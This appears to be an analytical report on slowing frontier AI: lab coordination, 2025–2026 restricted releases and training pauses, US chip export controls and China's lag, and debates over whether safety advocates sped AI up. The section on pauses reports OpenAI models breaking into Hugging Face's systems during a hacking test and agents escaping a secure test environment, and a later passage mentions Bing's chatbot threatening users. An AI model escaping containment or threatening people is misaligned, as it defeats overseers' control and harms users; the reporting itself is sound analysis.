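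Anthropic and Google DeepMind have not announced an agreement to slow down, which suggests that personal trust is not enough to produce one, even within the limits of the law. An agreement between the two companies would not have helped much with OpenAI close behind or ahead, so distrust of a single rival near the frontier can be enough to prevent a deal.

Developers also lack a good way to check on one another. Brundage, in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, argues that competitors need proof that others are taking precautions, so that they don't feel forced to cut corners to keep up. Training is much harder to check than release, because launches are public but outsiders may not learn for months that a company has started training a model.

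The simplest explanation for the lack of an agreement to slow down is that most developers did not want to slow down in those years, though wariness of rivals also seems a better explanation than antitrust law. Altman and Hoffman both criticized the pause letter, and neither suggested that the law was the obstacle. Anthropic has since become more open to a slowdown, but it said in 2026 that it would not pause alone and that a slowdown would have to be coordinated worldwide to keep the "least cautious" from catching up, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. A worldwide agreement would have to include Chinese developers. American companies would find it harder to check on them, and an American antitrust exemption would not reassure them.

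### Restricted releases and training pauses since 2025

Developers have delayed or restricted several models since 2025, apparently without coordinating. In February 2025, a trial suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help terrorists make biological weapons. Anthropic held the model back for ten days while staff studied the results, according to Hvylya, which cites TIME.

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because it was so good at hacking. According to *The Deferral Trap*, the company gave some technology partners access so that they could strengthen their defenses before others had similar models. Amodei said in June that withholding the model had hurt Anthropic commercially. The decision does not seem to have slowed development much, because Anthropic had two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, by the end of that month. OpenAI also restricted access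 to its GPT-Rosalind model, according to CSET's *'Too Dangerous to Release' Is Becoming AI's New Normal* (2026).

The US government then used an export control directive to suspend access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, but the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). A government can evidently impose a release delay within days.

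Anthropic has also tried to release a model without speeding up other developers. It limited how much Fable would help with building frontier language models, saying it was worried about accelerating AI development. The Center for AI Safety notes that critics suspected Anthropic of wanting to keep its competitors from benefiting. Both motives could be real. If the limits work, they would reduce one of the ways a release speeds up rivals, while Anthropic's own staff could still use its models for research.

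OpenAI went further in August 2026 and paused some of its training. The month before, its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal hacking test. Other tests suggested that an upcoming model, Astra, might have "critical" hacking abilities. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run for longer, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*. Smaller runs continued. This pause resembles the conditional pause that Anthropic described in 2023 more than OpenAI's later decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra does, because OpenAI stopped training while it improved its safeguards.

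Despite those improvements, OpenAI's agents escaped again from a supposedly secure test environment in September, and the company paused training a second time, according to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*. Anthropic also gave security as a reason for delaying its own training, and neither company is known to have made its delay conditional on the other's.

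## Comparing countries: chip export controls and China's lag

US export controls probably leave Chinese AI developers a few months further behind American ones than they would otherwise be. This hasn't delayed the frontier directly, because American companies have released every record-setting model since 2023. The controls may have enlarged a lead that those companies could have used for safety work, but there is no sign that any of them did so before 2026. Safety advocates can claim only part of the credit, since the US government adopted the controls for military and strategic reasons.

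### How the controls work

A company that wants to send a restricted chip to China needs a license from the US Commerce Department. Whether a chip is restricted depends mainly on its total processing performance (TPP), the trillions of operations it performs per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992, just above the original limit of 4,800. Its successor, the H100, has a TPP of nearly 16,000.

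The first rule, in October 2022, restricted a chip only if it also exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which compute about as fast as the A100 and H100 but exchange data more slowly, and sold them legally in China for a year. In October 2023 the department dropped the data-rate condition and added lower limits, one of them a TPP of 2,400. Nvidia then designed the H20, with a TPP of 2,368.

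The controls on chipmaking equipment limit what China can make for itself. The Dutch company ASML is almost the only maker of the advanced machines that etch circuits onto chips. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) reports that fewer than half of the chips made by China's leading manufacturer, SMIC, work, compared with 90% at Taiwan's TSMC on the same type of process. The US rules also cover foreign factories that use American technology, so they bar TSMC from making advanced AI chips for Chinese designers.

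Some of these restrictions are older than the 2022 rule. The Dutch government, under American pressure, had kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China since 2019, and in 2020 the United States cut the Chinese company Huawei off from TSMC. A comparison of China before and after October 2022 therefore misses part of the restrictions' effect on its chip industry.

### From the A100 to remote access

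| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The US restricts the A100, the H100 and chipmaking equipment |
| October 2023 | The US restricts the A800 and H800 as well, but the H20 remains legal |
| December 2024 | The US adds high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, and more equipment |
| January 2025 | The Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Trump administration never enforces |
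| April 2025 | The US requires licenses for the H20, which freezes Chinese orders |
| July 2025 | The US agrees to license the H20 again, and Chinese regulators soon discourage companies from buying it |
| December 2025 | President Trump says he will allow sales of the H200 to approved Chinese customers |
| January 2026 | The US starts to review H200 applications one by one |
| November 2026 | Nvidia says it has stopped shipping the H200 to China, and the US restricts remote access to chips abroad |

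Allowing the H200 was a much bigger concession than allowing the H20. The H200 computes as fast as the H100, which gives it nearly seven times the TPP of the H20, and it has more memory than the H100. Washington approved ten Chinese companies as buyers, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation to China in the quarter ending 25 October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia then stopped shipping them and did not say why.

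Beijing's own policy is a likely reason. The Chinese government wants to reduce its dependence on American technology and has withheld approval for large-scale imports. AsiaOne reports that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in November, waiting to enter mainland China. Together, they have about twice the raw computing power of the 400,000 chips Huawei aimed to make in 2025, even assuming all of Huawei's were its best model. At least for this chip, Beijing was limiting China's supply more than Washington was.

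The newest US rule covers chips that never enter China. Before November 2026, Chinese companies could rent restricted chips in foreign data centers. Now an operator needs a license to give companies headquartered in China access to more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance) at one data center or a linked group of them, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 H100s. A company that stayed within the limit and ran its chips at 40% of their top speed could repeat the training of DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model of early 2025, in a little over four months. Training a model near today's frontier would take far longer. The license requirement does not cover the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use. Data centers that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have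 until 17 February 2027 to get a license or stop.

The US Department of Commerce's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* also requires licenses for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk that buyers will pass the chips on. American-owned companies there are largely exempt.

The department has also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule. A separate rule would extend restrictions on blacklisted companies to the firms they own, but the department has put it on hold until 10 January 2027, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).

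### Who brought the controls about?

US officials have consistently justified the controls on security grounds. In 2022 they wanted to keep advanced chips out of Chinese weapons programs and surveillance. In the November 2026 rule, the US Department of Commerce cites weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote that rule. Nobody in these documents proposes slowing AI in general. Following an executive order called *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, officials now write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", which suggests that the government does not want to delay the technology.

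Still, people worried about AI safety were close to the decision. CSET, a research center, opened in 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy, a funder concerned about catastrophic risks from AI. Before 2022, CSET researchers recommended tighter controls on chipmaking equipment, and several took jobs in the Biden White House. One was CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, who had long worried about such risks but left the government a few months before the first rule came out.

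It is hard to say how much difference safety advocates made, because CSET also employed plenty of people with conventional security concerns and the public record does not show who first proposed the limits on AI chips. The earlier measures against Huawei and on ASML's machines suggest that the United States would have restricted China's chips in some form anyway. Safety advocates may have made the 2022 rule earlier, stricter or better aimed at AI. If they brought it forward by a year, they deserve credit only for the effect of that year.

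Their later support was more open but less successful. In January 2025, Amodei publicly argued for stronger controls. Jensen Huang, then the head of Nvidia, lobbied against them, and the administration loosened the rules on the H20 and the H200.

The export controls also had the support of national security officials under two presidents and mostly hurt foreign companies. A rule that slowed OpenAI or Google would have to pass without either advantage.

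### How far behind are Chinese models?

Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months on the ECI, with gaps of four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. The table shows the lag for models that set a Chinese record between December 2025 and April 2026, based on newer Epoch AI scores.

| Chinese model | Release date | ECI score | First American model to score as high | Lag in months |
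|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | 146.5 | o3, April 2025 | 7.5 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 31 March 2026 | 149.1 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 7.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | 148.2 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 5.7 |
| GLM-5.1 | 7 April 2026 | 149.9 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 8.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | 151.6 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 5.0 |

These gaps average 6.8 months, but individual values are unreliable. The lag appears to fall from eight months to five between GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6, which were released 13 days apart. Their scores differ by only 1.7 points, while the interval around each score is about ten points wide.

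The lag in months can also shrink while the gap in points grows. The 14-month maximum is probably the time Chinese developers took to match GPT-4. If so, they caught up with it in May 2024, when the best American model, GPT-4o, was only about 2.5 points better than GPT-4. Kimi K2.6 was only five months behind, but about six points below the best American model at the time. The 2024 lag was long partly because the best American models had barely improved for a year, so a Chinese model could be nearly as good as them and still count as a year behind.

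The US government's estimate comes from separate tests. In April 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates models for the Commerce Department, ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields. It estimated a capability score from the results, using a method similar to Epoch AI's and giving each field equal weight. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier. The model looked only about two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report.

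CAISI's figure deserves more trust because CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and included two that DeepSeek could not have trained on. DeepSeek V4 Pro came within three percentage points of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on three mathematics tests, but it scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on an unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language. Overall, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, on a scale where every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. If DeepSeek V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 therefore has about a 93% chance.

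News reports often give much smaller gaps. Bloomberg Intelligence put the shortfall at 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-owned China Daily, put it at around 3% by October. Such percentages can shrink because a test has become too easy to separate good models from very good ones. The gap was still wide in July on a harder test, a British and American study of hacking ability. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026).

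China's lag in released models seems to have been about seven or eight months up to spring 2026, and the evidence since then is mixed. Its lag behind the models American developers have in-house is probably longer. OpenAI, for example, had GPT-4 for about seven months before anyone outside could measure it.

### China's computing power

No one has a reliable total for China's AI chips. The estimates cover different years and count different things:

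| Source of compute | Estimate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | About 1 million Nvidia chips in 2024 | Most were weakened versions made for China |
| Domestic production | 200,000 Huawei chips in 2024, and a target of 400,000 for 2025 | Some contained parts made in Taiwan |
| Smuggling | Tens of thousands of top Nvidia chips by mid-2025, or more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted chips by December 2026 | Smugglers hide their trade, and the two figures may not cover the same thing |
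| Foreign cloud | No total, but $12.58 billion of business delayed or cancelled after the November 2026 rule | Contracts may run for years |

Blablová and Rahman collected figures for imports, Huawei's output and smuggling up to mid-2025. In 2024, Nvidia legally delivered five times as many chips as Huawei made, but the gap in computing power was smaller. Huawei's 910B performs 376 trillion operations a second and Nvidia's H20 performs 148 trillion, so if all of Nvidia's chips had been H20s, Huawei's would have had half as much computing power in total. But some were H800s, which are much faster. The H20 also moves data in and out of memory faster than the 910B, and Nvidia's software is far better, so Huawei's real share was lower than these numbers suggest.

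Huawei's chips are also not entirely domestic. Blablová and Rahman cite an estimate that TSMC made more than two million processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) for Huawei's shell companies after the controls came in. Huawei's newer 910C uses two dies per chip, so this would be enough for about a million 910Cs, or two and a half years of production at the 2025 target. Because TSMC made these dies, the chips that use them should not count as evidence that the equipment controls failed.

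The larger smuggling figure and the cloud figure come from the research firm SemiAnalysis, as summarized in AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If each chip needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, 1.5 gigawatts could power 750,000 to a million chips. That would make smuggling one of China's main sources of compute and mean that the controls let through far more chips than most people assumed in 2025. A claim this large needs better support than a second-hand summary.

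### How much of the lag do the controls explain?

Chinese developers were behind before the controls could have affected them. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, while Chinese companies could still buy Nvidia's best chips. No Chinese developer had a comparable model at the time. The October 2022 rule still allowed sales of Nvidia's H800 chip for another year, so for most of 2023 a Chinese company could legally buy nearly the same computing power as an American one.

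After that, the controls probably did reduce the compute available for training. A rough formula gives an idea of what this was worth. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, effective compute grows ninefold. If capability depends only on effective compute, having k times as much compute for training puts a developer ahead by

months gained = 12 × ln k / ln 9.

If the controls cut a Chinese developer's training compute by a third, k is 1.5 and the controls account for about two months of its lag. If they cut it by half, they account for just under four months. A cut of three quarters would account for nearly eight months, which is the whole average lag.

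Nobody knows how much the controls cut Chinese companies' compute, and the cut must have differed from company to company. A reduction of between a third and 60% seems plausible after 2023, given a million legally imported chips in 2024, some smuggling and access to rented chips abroad. By the formula, that would mean a lag of two to five months. This is a guess, and the formula may exaggerate the value of compute. Kimi K2.5 used about an eleventh of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-5, which should have put it 13 months behind, but it came out less than six months after GPT-5 with a slightly lower score. Either Moonshot made up the difference in other ways or compute matters less than the formula assumes, in which case the controls also explain less of China's lag.

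One way to make up the difference is distillation, in which a developer asks a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. This is much cheaper than finding out the same things independently. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models. Distillation makes the controls look weaker than they are, because it shortens the lag without adding chips. But it cannot easily take a follower past the leader, so the lag might shrink to a few months and then stop.

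Stockpiles also delay the effect of export controls. DeepSeek's parent company, a hedge fund, had bought about 10,000 A100s before the first rule. Chips like these can train models for several years, so a rule from 2022 or 2023 may not have its full effect until 2025 or later.

Differences in spending, by contrast, make the controls look more effective than they are. Alibaba promised in February 2025 to spend about $53 billion on cloud and AI over three years, whereas Microsoft planned to spend about $80 billion on AI data centers in a single year. Chinese developers would have bought fewer chips than American ones even without the controls. But the effects of smaller budgets and export controls are hard to separate, because a company that expects to be refused the best chips has less reason to raise money for them.

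### A better comparison

Comparing Alibaba with the French developer Mistral, which could buy any chip it could afford, gives a crude check on the effect of export controls. Mistral Medium 3, released in May 2025, scored 134.9 on the ECI, while a Qwen3 model that Alibaba had released the week before scored 139.4, according to Epoch AI. Unrestricted access to chips was not enough to keep Mistral ahead of China. However, Mistral has far less money and fewer engineers than Alibaba, so the comparison is weak evidence of how Alibaba would have done with better chips.

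Comparing Chinese developers with one another would be more informative, since the controls do not affect them equally. The November 2026 rule is a good opportunity to do this, because some Chinese companies train mostly on chips they rent in Southeast Asia and others train mostly in China. If the two groups were improving at the same pace before the February deadline, and the renters then fell three months behind the others, three months would be a fair estimate of how much the rule delayed them.

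Several things could undermine this comparison. The heaviest renters are probably the largest companies, which can adapt most easily, and AIAIAI.FYI reports that Chinese developers may move training back to China and serve their users from abroad. Renters would then compete for chips with everyone else in China and slow them down too, hiding part of the effect. Outsiders would also need to know how much each company rents.

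Zhipu AI already allows one such comparison. The United States put the company on its trade blacklist in January 2025, which should have made it harder for Zhipu than for most of its rivals to get American chips. In June 2026, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 reached the top of a global ranking for coding agents, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. A single ranking is weak evidence, and Zhipu may have got American chips through other companies, but this result would be hard to explain if the blacklisting had set Zhipu back a year.

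### DeepSeek and the case that the controls backfired

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's o1 just over a month after o1's full release. Many people took it as proof that the controls had failed. DeepSeek had trained the underlying model, DeepSeek-V3, on 2,048 H800s in about two months. It put the cost at $5.6 million, which covered chip time for training the final model but not the earlier research or the price of the chips.

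DeepSeek's success is weak evidence that the controls failed, because it used H800 chips, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. It exposed a large gap in the first version of the controls, but the US government had closed that gap 15 months earlier. Amodei argued at the time that DeepSeek-V3 roughly matched American models seven to ten months older, at about the cost one would expect given how quickly training was getting cheaper. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money, and he had no obvious reason to overstate the controls' effect.

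The better argument that the controls backfired is about incentives. A company with few chips has to use them well, and DeepSeek found several ways to do so. Its models are still cheap. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, and ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive across the seven. DeepSeek also publishes its methods, so American developers can apply them to much larger stocks of chips. By the formula above, a method that made American training 20% more efficient would bring the frontier forward by a month, if no American developer would soon have found it anyway. That condition is doubtful, because efficiency saves American companies a great deal of money and they have many more people looking for it.

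The controls have also given Huawei customers. Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market fell from 90% before the controls to 50% in May 2025, according to Huang, who was lobbying against them. Blablová and Rahman found that the best Chinese chips were about ten times slower than Western ones in 2018 and about three times slower in 2025. But the Chinese government had named hardware as a weakness in its 2017 AI plan and was subsidizing chipmakers before the controls. Its refusal to allow imports of the H200 suggests that it would have built a domestic industry under almost any American policy, though perhaps more slowly and with more resistance from companies that preferred Nvidia.

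### Do the controls get stronger with time?

Supporters of the controls reply that small supplies of chips matter less each year. One H100 running for three months at 40% of its top speed performs about 3 × 10^21 operations. At that rate, training GPT-4 would take about 7,000 H100s, and training Grok 4 would take more than 160,000. A smuggling ring could plausibly supply 7,000 chips to a single developer, but 160,000 is close to Huawei's whole output in 2024, and dozens of Chinese developers share the available chips.

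Running models also takes more chips than it used to. Reasoning models need more computing per answer, agents run for hours, and developers use the same models to do their research. A developer with few chips might train a good model but be unable to offer it to many users or run many copies in its own laboratory. The ECI measures how good a model is, not how many copies its owner can run, so it would not show this limit. If AI systems come to do most AI research, the number of copies could matter more than a few months' difference in quality.

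If the controls were having a growing effect, China's lag should have increased between 2023 and 2026, but on most measures it stayed level or shrank. However, the rules were also loosened and evaded during those years, and much of the growth in training compute is recent. Blablová and Rahman expected in 2025 that China would be at a substantial disadvantage for the rest of the decade unless the controls eroded. The sale of the H200 and the reported scale of smuggling look like that kind of erosion.

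### Does slowing China slow the frontier?

The controls could have directly delayed the frontier only if a Chinese developer would otherwise have overtaken the Americans. Two to five months of extra progress would not have been enough to overcome the average lag of seven months, but it might have been when the gap was narrowest.

The controls may even have helped American developers go faster. Chips were scarce in 2023, and any H100 that Nvidia could not sell in China was available to other buyers. But each H20, a cut-down version of the same design, used factory capacity that could have produced an H100, and nobody got the difference in computing power. It is unclear which effect was larger.

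Export controls could have made it either easier or harder for American companies to slow down. A Chinese rival close behind gives those companies a reason to hurry and an argument against regulation. When Chinese models caught up somewhat in the summer of 2026, the pressure on American developers increased, according to *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026). If the controls kept China further behind in earlier years, they may have spared American developers some of that pressure. But a policy of staying as far ahead as possible is also a reason not to slow down, and it gives Beijing a reason to distrust any American proposal that both countries slow down together.

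American developers could still have used their seven-month lead over China for safety work, and that would have been a useful amount of time. But each company worries mainly about its American rivals, which are much closer to it than the Chinese developers are. If OpenAI had stopped for three months in 2024, it would have stayed ahead of every Chinese developer but quite possibly fallen behind Anthropic or Google. The American companies could use the national lead for safety work only if they made an agreement or their government ordered it, and neither happened between 2022 and 2025.

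The delays of 2026 were small by comparison. Anthropic's six-week delay equals about a fifth of a seven-month lead, and OpenAI's two-week pause in reinforcement learning equals about a fifteenth. Neither company is known to have decided that it could delay because China was far enough behind. The clearest case so far of anyone giving up part of the lead is the US government's decision to license H200 exports in return for a 25% tariff.

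## Counterfactual estimates: did safety advocates speed AI up?

Safety advocates have probably sped up frontier AI more than they have slowed it, with a net effect of perhaps several months. Most of that acceleration began before 2022, when people worried about AI helped found OpenAI and scale up its language models. The slowing efforts of 2022 to 2025 look close to neutral once their side effects are counted. These are all rough guesses that depend mostly on how soon someone else would have built the same models.

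### The charge

In 2025 the critic Remmelt Ellen argued that Anthropic's founders had in effect been "moderate accelerationists" from the start. His case begins at OpenAI, where Dario Amodei co-led the team behind GPT-2 and GPT-3. According to the journalist Karen Hao, Amodei wanted OpenAI to scale up its language models as fast as possible without releasing them immediately, which would give it a lead over less careful developers. He wanted to train GPT-3 on all 10,000 chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer, while some colleagues preferred smaller steps. At the time, researchers considered a training run large if it used a few dozen chips.

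The team then published its methods. In January 2020 it released a paper on "scaling laws", which relate a language model's performance to its size, training data and compute. Most of Anthropic's founding team worked on that paper. The GPT-3 paper followed later that year, describing a model ten times larger than any earlier one of its kind. Researchers at Google, DeepMind and Meta soon pressed their managers for the resources to do similar work.

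Safety advocates also supplied money and staff. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, invested in Anthropic's first funding round. The crypto entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried later invested $500 million in the company, and prominent people in AI safety encouraged engineers to work there.

Ellen guesses that without OpenAI, a product like ChatGPT would have arrived at least a few years later. In a 2026 forum debate, one participant argued that OpenAI and Anthropic account for a huge share of the past decade's progress, and that helping to create them should count as AI capabilities work. On this view, safety advocates contributed ideas as well as labor. Because they took superintelligence and self-improving AI seriously when most researchers found such talk embarrassing, they had a better idea of what to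 build next, which might help explain how Anthropic caught up with much larger rivals.

Another participant thought this no longer applied. Safety advocates were once a large share of the few people who believed in general AI, but by 2026 the whole industry believed in it, so one more person drawn in by safety concerns would add little. Even if that is right, it doesn't reduce the acceleration that had already happened.

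### Would someone else have done it?

The usual reply to the claim that safety advocates sped AI up is that others would have done the same work anyway. If a rival would have trained a model like GPT-3 six months later, OpenAI brought it forward by only six months, however important the model turned out to be.

There is decent evidence that rivals were able to scale up language models. Google's researchers had invented the transformer, the network design that GPT-3 uses, and by December 2021 Google's GLaM held the ECI record. But GLaM appeared about 18 months after GPT-3, so its makers already knew that the approach worked. Hao reports that Google's leaders adopted a proposal to pool the company's compute for one giant model only after ChatGPT frightened them. A Chinese researcher told her that no team in China could have raised $1 billion for a technology whose uses nobody could yet describe.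 It seems likely that someone else would have scaled up language models within a couple of years, but quite unlikely within a month or two.

The argument that someone else would have filled the gap is more convincing for money. Tallinn says Anthropic's founders would certainly have raised as much without him, perhaps on better terms, but did not want venture capitalists' interest in profit to shape their early strategy. He told Semafor that he invests in AI to "displace money that doesn't care" (*The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*, 2023). If he only displaced other money, he barely sped AI up. In that case, his investment could have helped safety only if it mattered who owned the shares, and he thinks his approach failed.

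Tallinn concedes that safety-minded investors may have helped Anthropic recruit. Some critics think this was the main effect, because many early employees joined a company that people they trusted had endorsed. Engineers with the right skills were probably harder to replace than the investors' money.

The argument also gets weaker when a whole group relies on it. Suppose ten safety-minded engineers each take a job at an AI company because one of the other nine would otherwise take it. Each is right, but if all ten had refused, the company might have had to wait. The charge is about safety advocates as a group, so the relevant counterfactual is one in which most of them stayed away.

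### Training from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way to make a model more helpful and better behaved. People compare pairs of its answers, a second model learns to predict which they will prefer, and the developer trains the first model to produce answers that the second one rates highly. Paul Christiano developed the method at OpenAI with Amodei and others as a first step towards aligning more powerful systems, but it also helped turn language models into products.

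Christiano guesses that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 put him among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI, but not among the top ten. He thinks he sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent in those years and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. These estimates are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days. He argues that other training methods worked nearly as well, and that developers would have adopted RLHF anyway once it became commercially important.

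Oliver Habryka thought this estimate was far too low. In early 2023 he argued that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had caused roughly $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano gave more credit to the chat interface, free public access and improvements in the underlying model. Their disagreement turned out to be smaller than it had seemed. Habryka put total AI investment at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so $10 billion was 2% to 5% of it. Christiano then estimated that withholding ChatGPT would have delayed advanced AI by 1 to 4 weeks. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, and attributed at least half of ChatGPT's effect to RLHF.

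Microsoft's Bing chatbot provided a rough test soon afterwards. Habryka believed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and took its threats against users as a sign that the alternatives to RLHF were not good enough to sell. Others replied that Microsoft might have trained it badly, since earlier models without RLHF did not have some of the same faults. The episode can't settle much, because it involves only one chatbot and people were partly guessing how it was trained.

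Christiano also warned against crediting each cause with the whole boom. Cheap chips, transformers, Google's caution, GPT-3 and ChatGPT all mattered, but if each is separately credited with $10 billion or two years, the total soon far exceeds the boom itself.

### Is a careful developer worth some speed?

Other defenders accept that safety advocates sped AI up, but think having careful people at the frontier is worth it. In July 2025 Holden Karnofsky told Robert Wiblin, a podcast host, that if Anthropic slowed down, some rivals would think "This is awesome!" because they would have a better chance of winning and of hiring ambitious staff. 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, a summary of the same interview, lists what he thinks a careful company at the frontier can offer: cheap safety measures that others copy, trial versions of policies that governments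 could later require, and data on what advanced AI can do. Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to its president, but some evidence partly supports him. Other companies have adopted classifiers like Anthropic's, and lawmakers have borrowed from its scaling policy.

People make a similar case for the grant to OpenAI, which came with a seat on the company's board. A commenter in the forum discussion *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?* thinks it was quite likely the best grant Open Philanthropy ever made. That is hard to reconcile with what the board achieved, since it dismissed Altman in November 2023 and he was back within days.

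In mid-2023, one critic guessed that competition from Anthropic had sped AI up by three to five months, mostly by pressuring OpenAI to rush out ChatGPT and GPT-4. Karnofsky replied that releasing a product earlier does not bring later AI forward by the same amount. He argued that even without ChatGPT's release, established developers had enough money to keep scaling at nearly full speed, and GPT-4 would have impressed investors just as much. He added that later releases would also have delayed government attention. His argument seems right about the size of the effect, though he acknowledged that he had worried in mid-2022 about this kind of acceleration.

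### The overhang argument

Some early OpenAI staff thought that moving fast could help safety. If nobody trained large models for several years, chips would keep getting cheaper, and whoever then tried could scale up suddenly. Using up this overhang of untapped computing power early would make later progress slower and more gradual. The time lost would also come early, when it is less useful to safety research than time closer to the arrival of advanced AI.

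Christiano gives a simple version with numbers. Suppose that acceleration costs the world one year now, but half a year comes back later because the easy gains are already gone. If a later year is worth twice as much for safety as a year now, the two effects balance. More generally, the change in useful time, measured in early years, is

r × w − 1,

where r is the share of the lost year that comes back and w is how many early years one late year is worth.

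| Share returned (r) | w = 1 | w = 2 | w = 5 | w = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −0.75 | −0.5 | +0.25 | +1.5 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +1.5 | +4 |
| 0.75 | −0.25 | +0.5 | +2.75 | +6.5 |

People who care most about the final period should therefore be the most tolerant of early acceleration. Christiano thinks most safety work so far is worth less than a tenth as much as work done close to the danger. Larsen and colleagues' 2022 estimate implies a w of five to ten, though they wanted to slow AI down. With w at 10, an early speed-up is a net gain if slightly more than a tenth of the lost time is regained later.

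The other value, r, is harder to estimate. In Anthropic's normal year, compute and methods each improve threefold. If developers train nothing larger for a year while compute keeps growing at that rate and methods do not improve, they restart with three times the compute. That is worth half a year of normal progress, so r is 0.5. r would be higher if methods also kept improving, and lower if companies bought fewer chips because they could not use them for training.

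Speeding AI up early could even make later progress faster. Ellen points out that demand for chips leads companies to make more of them, so using up today's supply may just lead to a larger one. Early investment can also compound, and an extra $2 billion that grows by 20% a year becomes more than $12 billion in ten years. So far there is no clear sign that later progress has slowed to offset an early speedup, since training compute grew almost as fast after GPT-4 as before it, and capability grew faster. But nobody knows how fast either would have grown after a later start.

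Even when the two effects balance, powerful AI arrives half a year sooner. If the overhang argument is right, the lost time may have had little value, but some time was lost unless r is at least 1. Christiano doesn't think the argument justifies what OpenAI did. He thinks the benefit was real and greater than the value of the safety research that people would have done in the lost time. But he thinks other harms outweighed that benefit, including that safety advocates had less time to build up their field. He guesses that faster progress went from helpful to harmful around the time of GPT-3.

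### Would a pause backfire?

The same formula works in reverse for a pause. An early one-year pause gains one early year and loses r late years, so it is worth 1 − r × w. Anyone who defends the rush to GPT-3 because of overhang should therefore expect an early pause to do harm, and believing that a pause in 2023 would have helped is a reason to judge the rush more harshly.

A late pause is different because the time it gains is also valuable. If the months gained and the months lost are worth about the same, a pause helps whenever r is below 1. Amodei can reject a pause in 2023 and support one in 2026 without contradicting himself, if he thinks 2026 is close enough to the end.

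The AI researcher Nora Belrose made the fullest case against a pause in *AI pause will likely backfire*, her contribution to an online debate in September 2023. One of her arguments is that chips would keep improving during a pause, creating an overhang. She expects their performance per dollar to keep doubling every 2.5 years, which would make AI systems at least 16 times faster after a ten-year pause. If the pause ended all at once, capability could jump suddenly, leaving developers little time to notice and correct problems.

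Her figures suggest that AI would jump ahead when a pause ended, but by much less than the pause had delayed it. At ninefold growth a year, a 16-fold gain is worth about 15 months of progress. If developers made up all of it on the day a ten-year pause ended, AI would still be almost nine years later than without the pause. After a six-month pause, better chips alone would make up about three weeks. Developers would probably also stockpile chips and improve their methods, so the overhang would be larger. But Belrose is more worried about the speed of the jump than about its date, and a jump of 15 months' progress could be dangerous even if it came almost nine years late.

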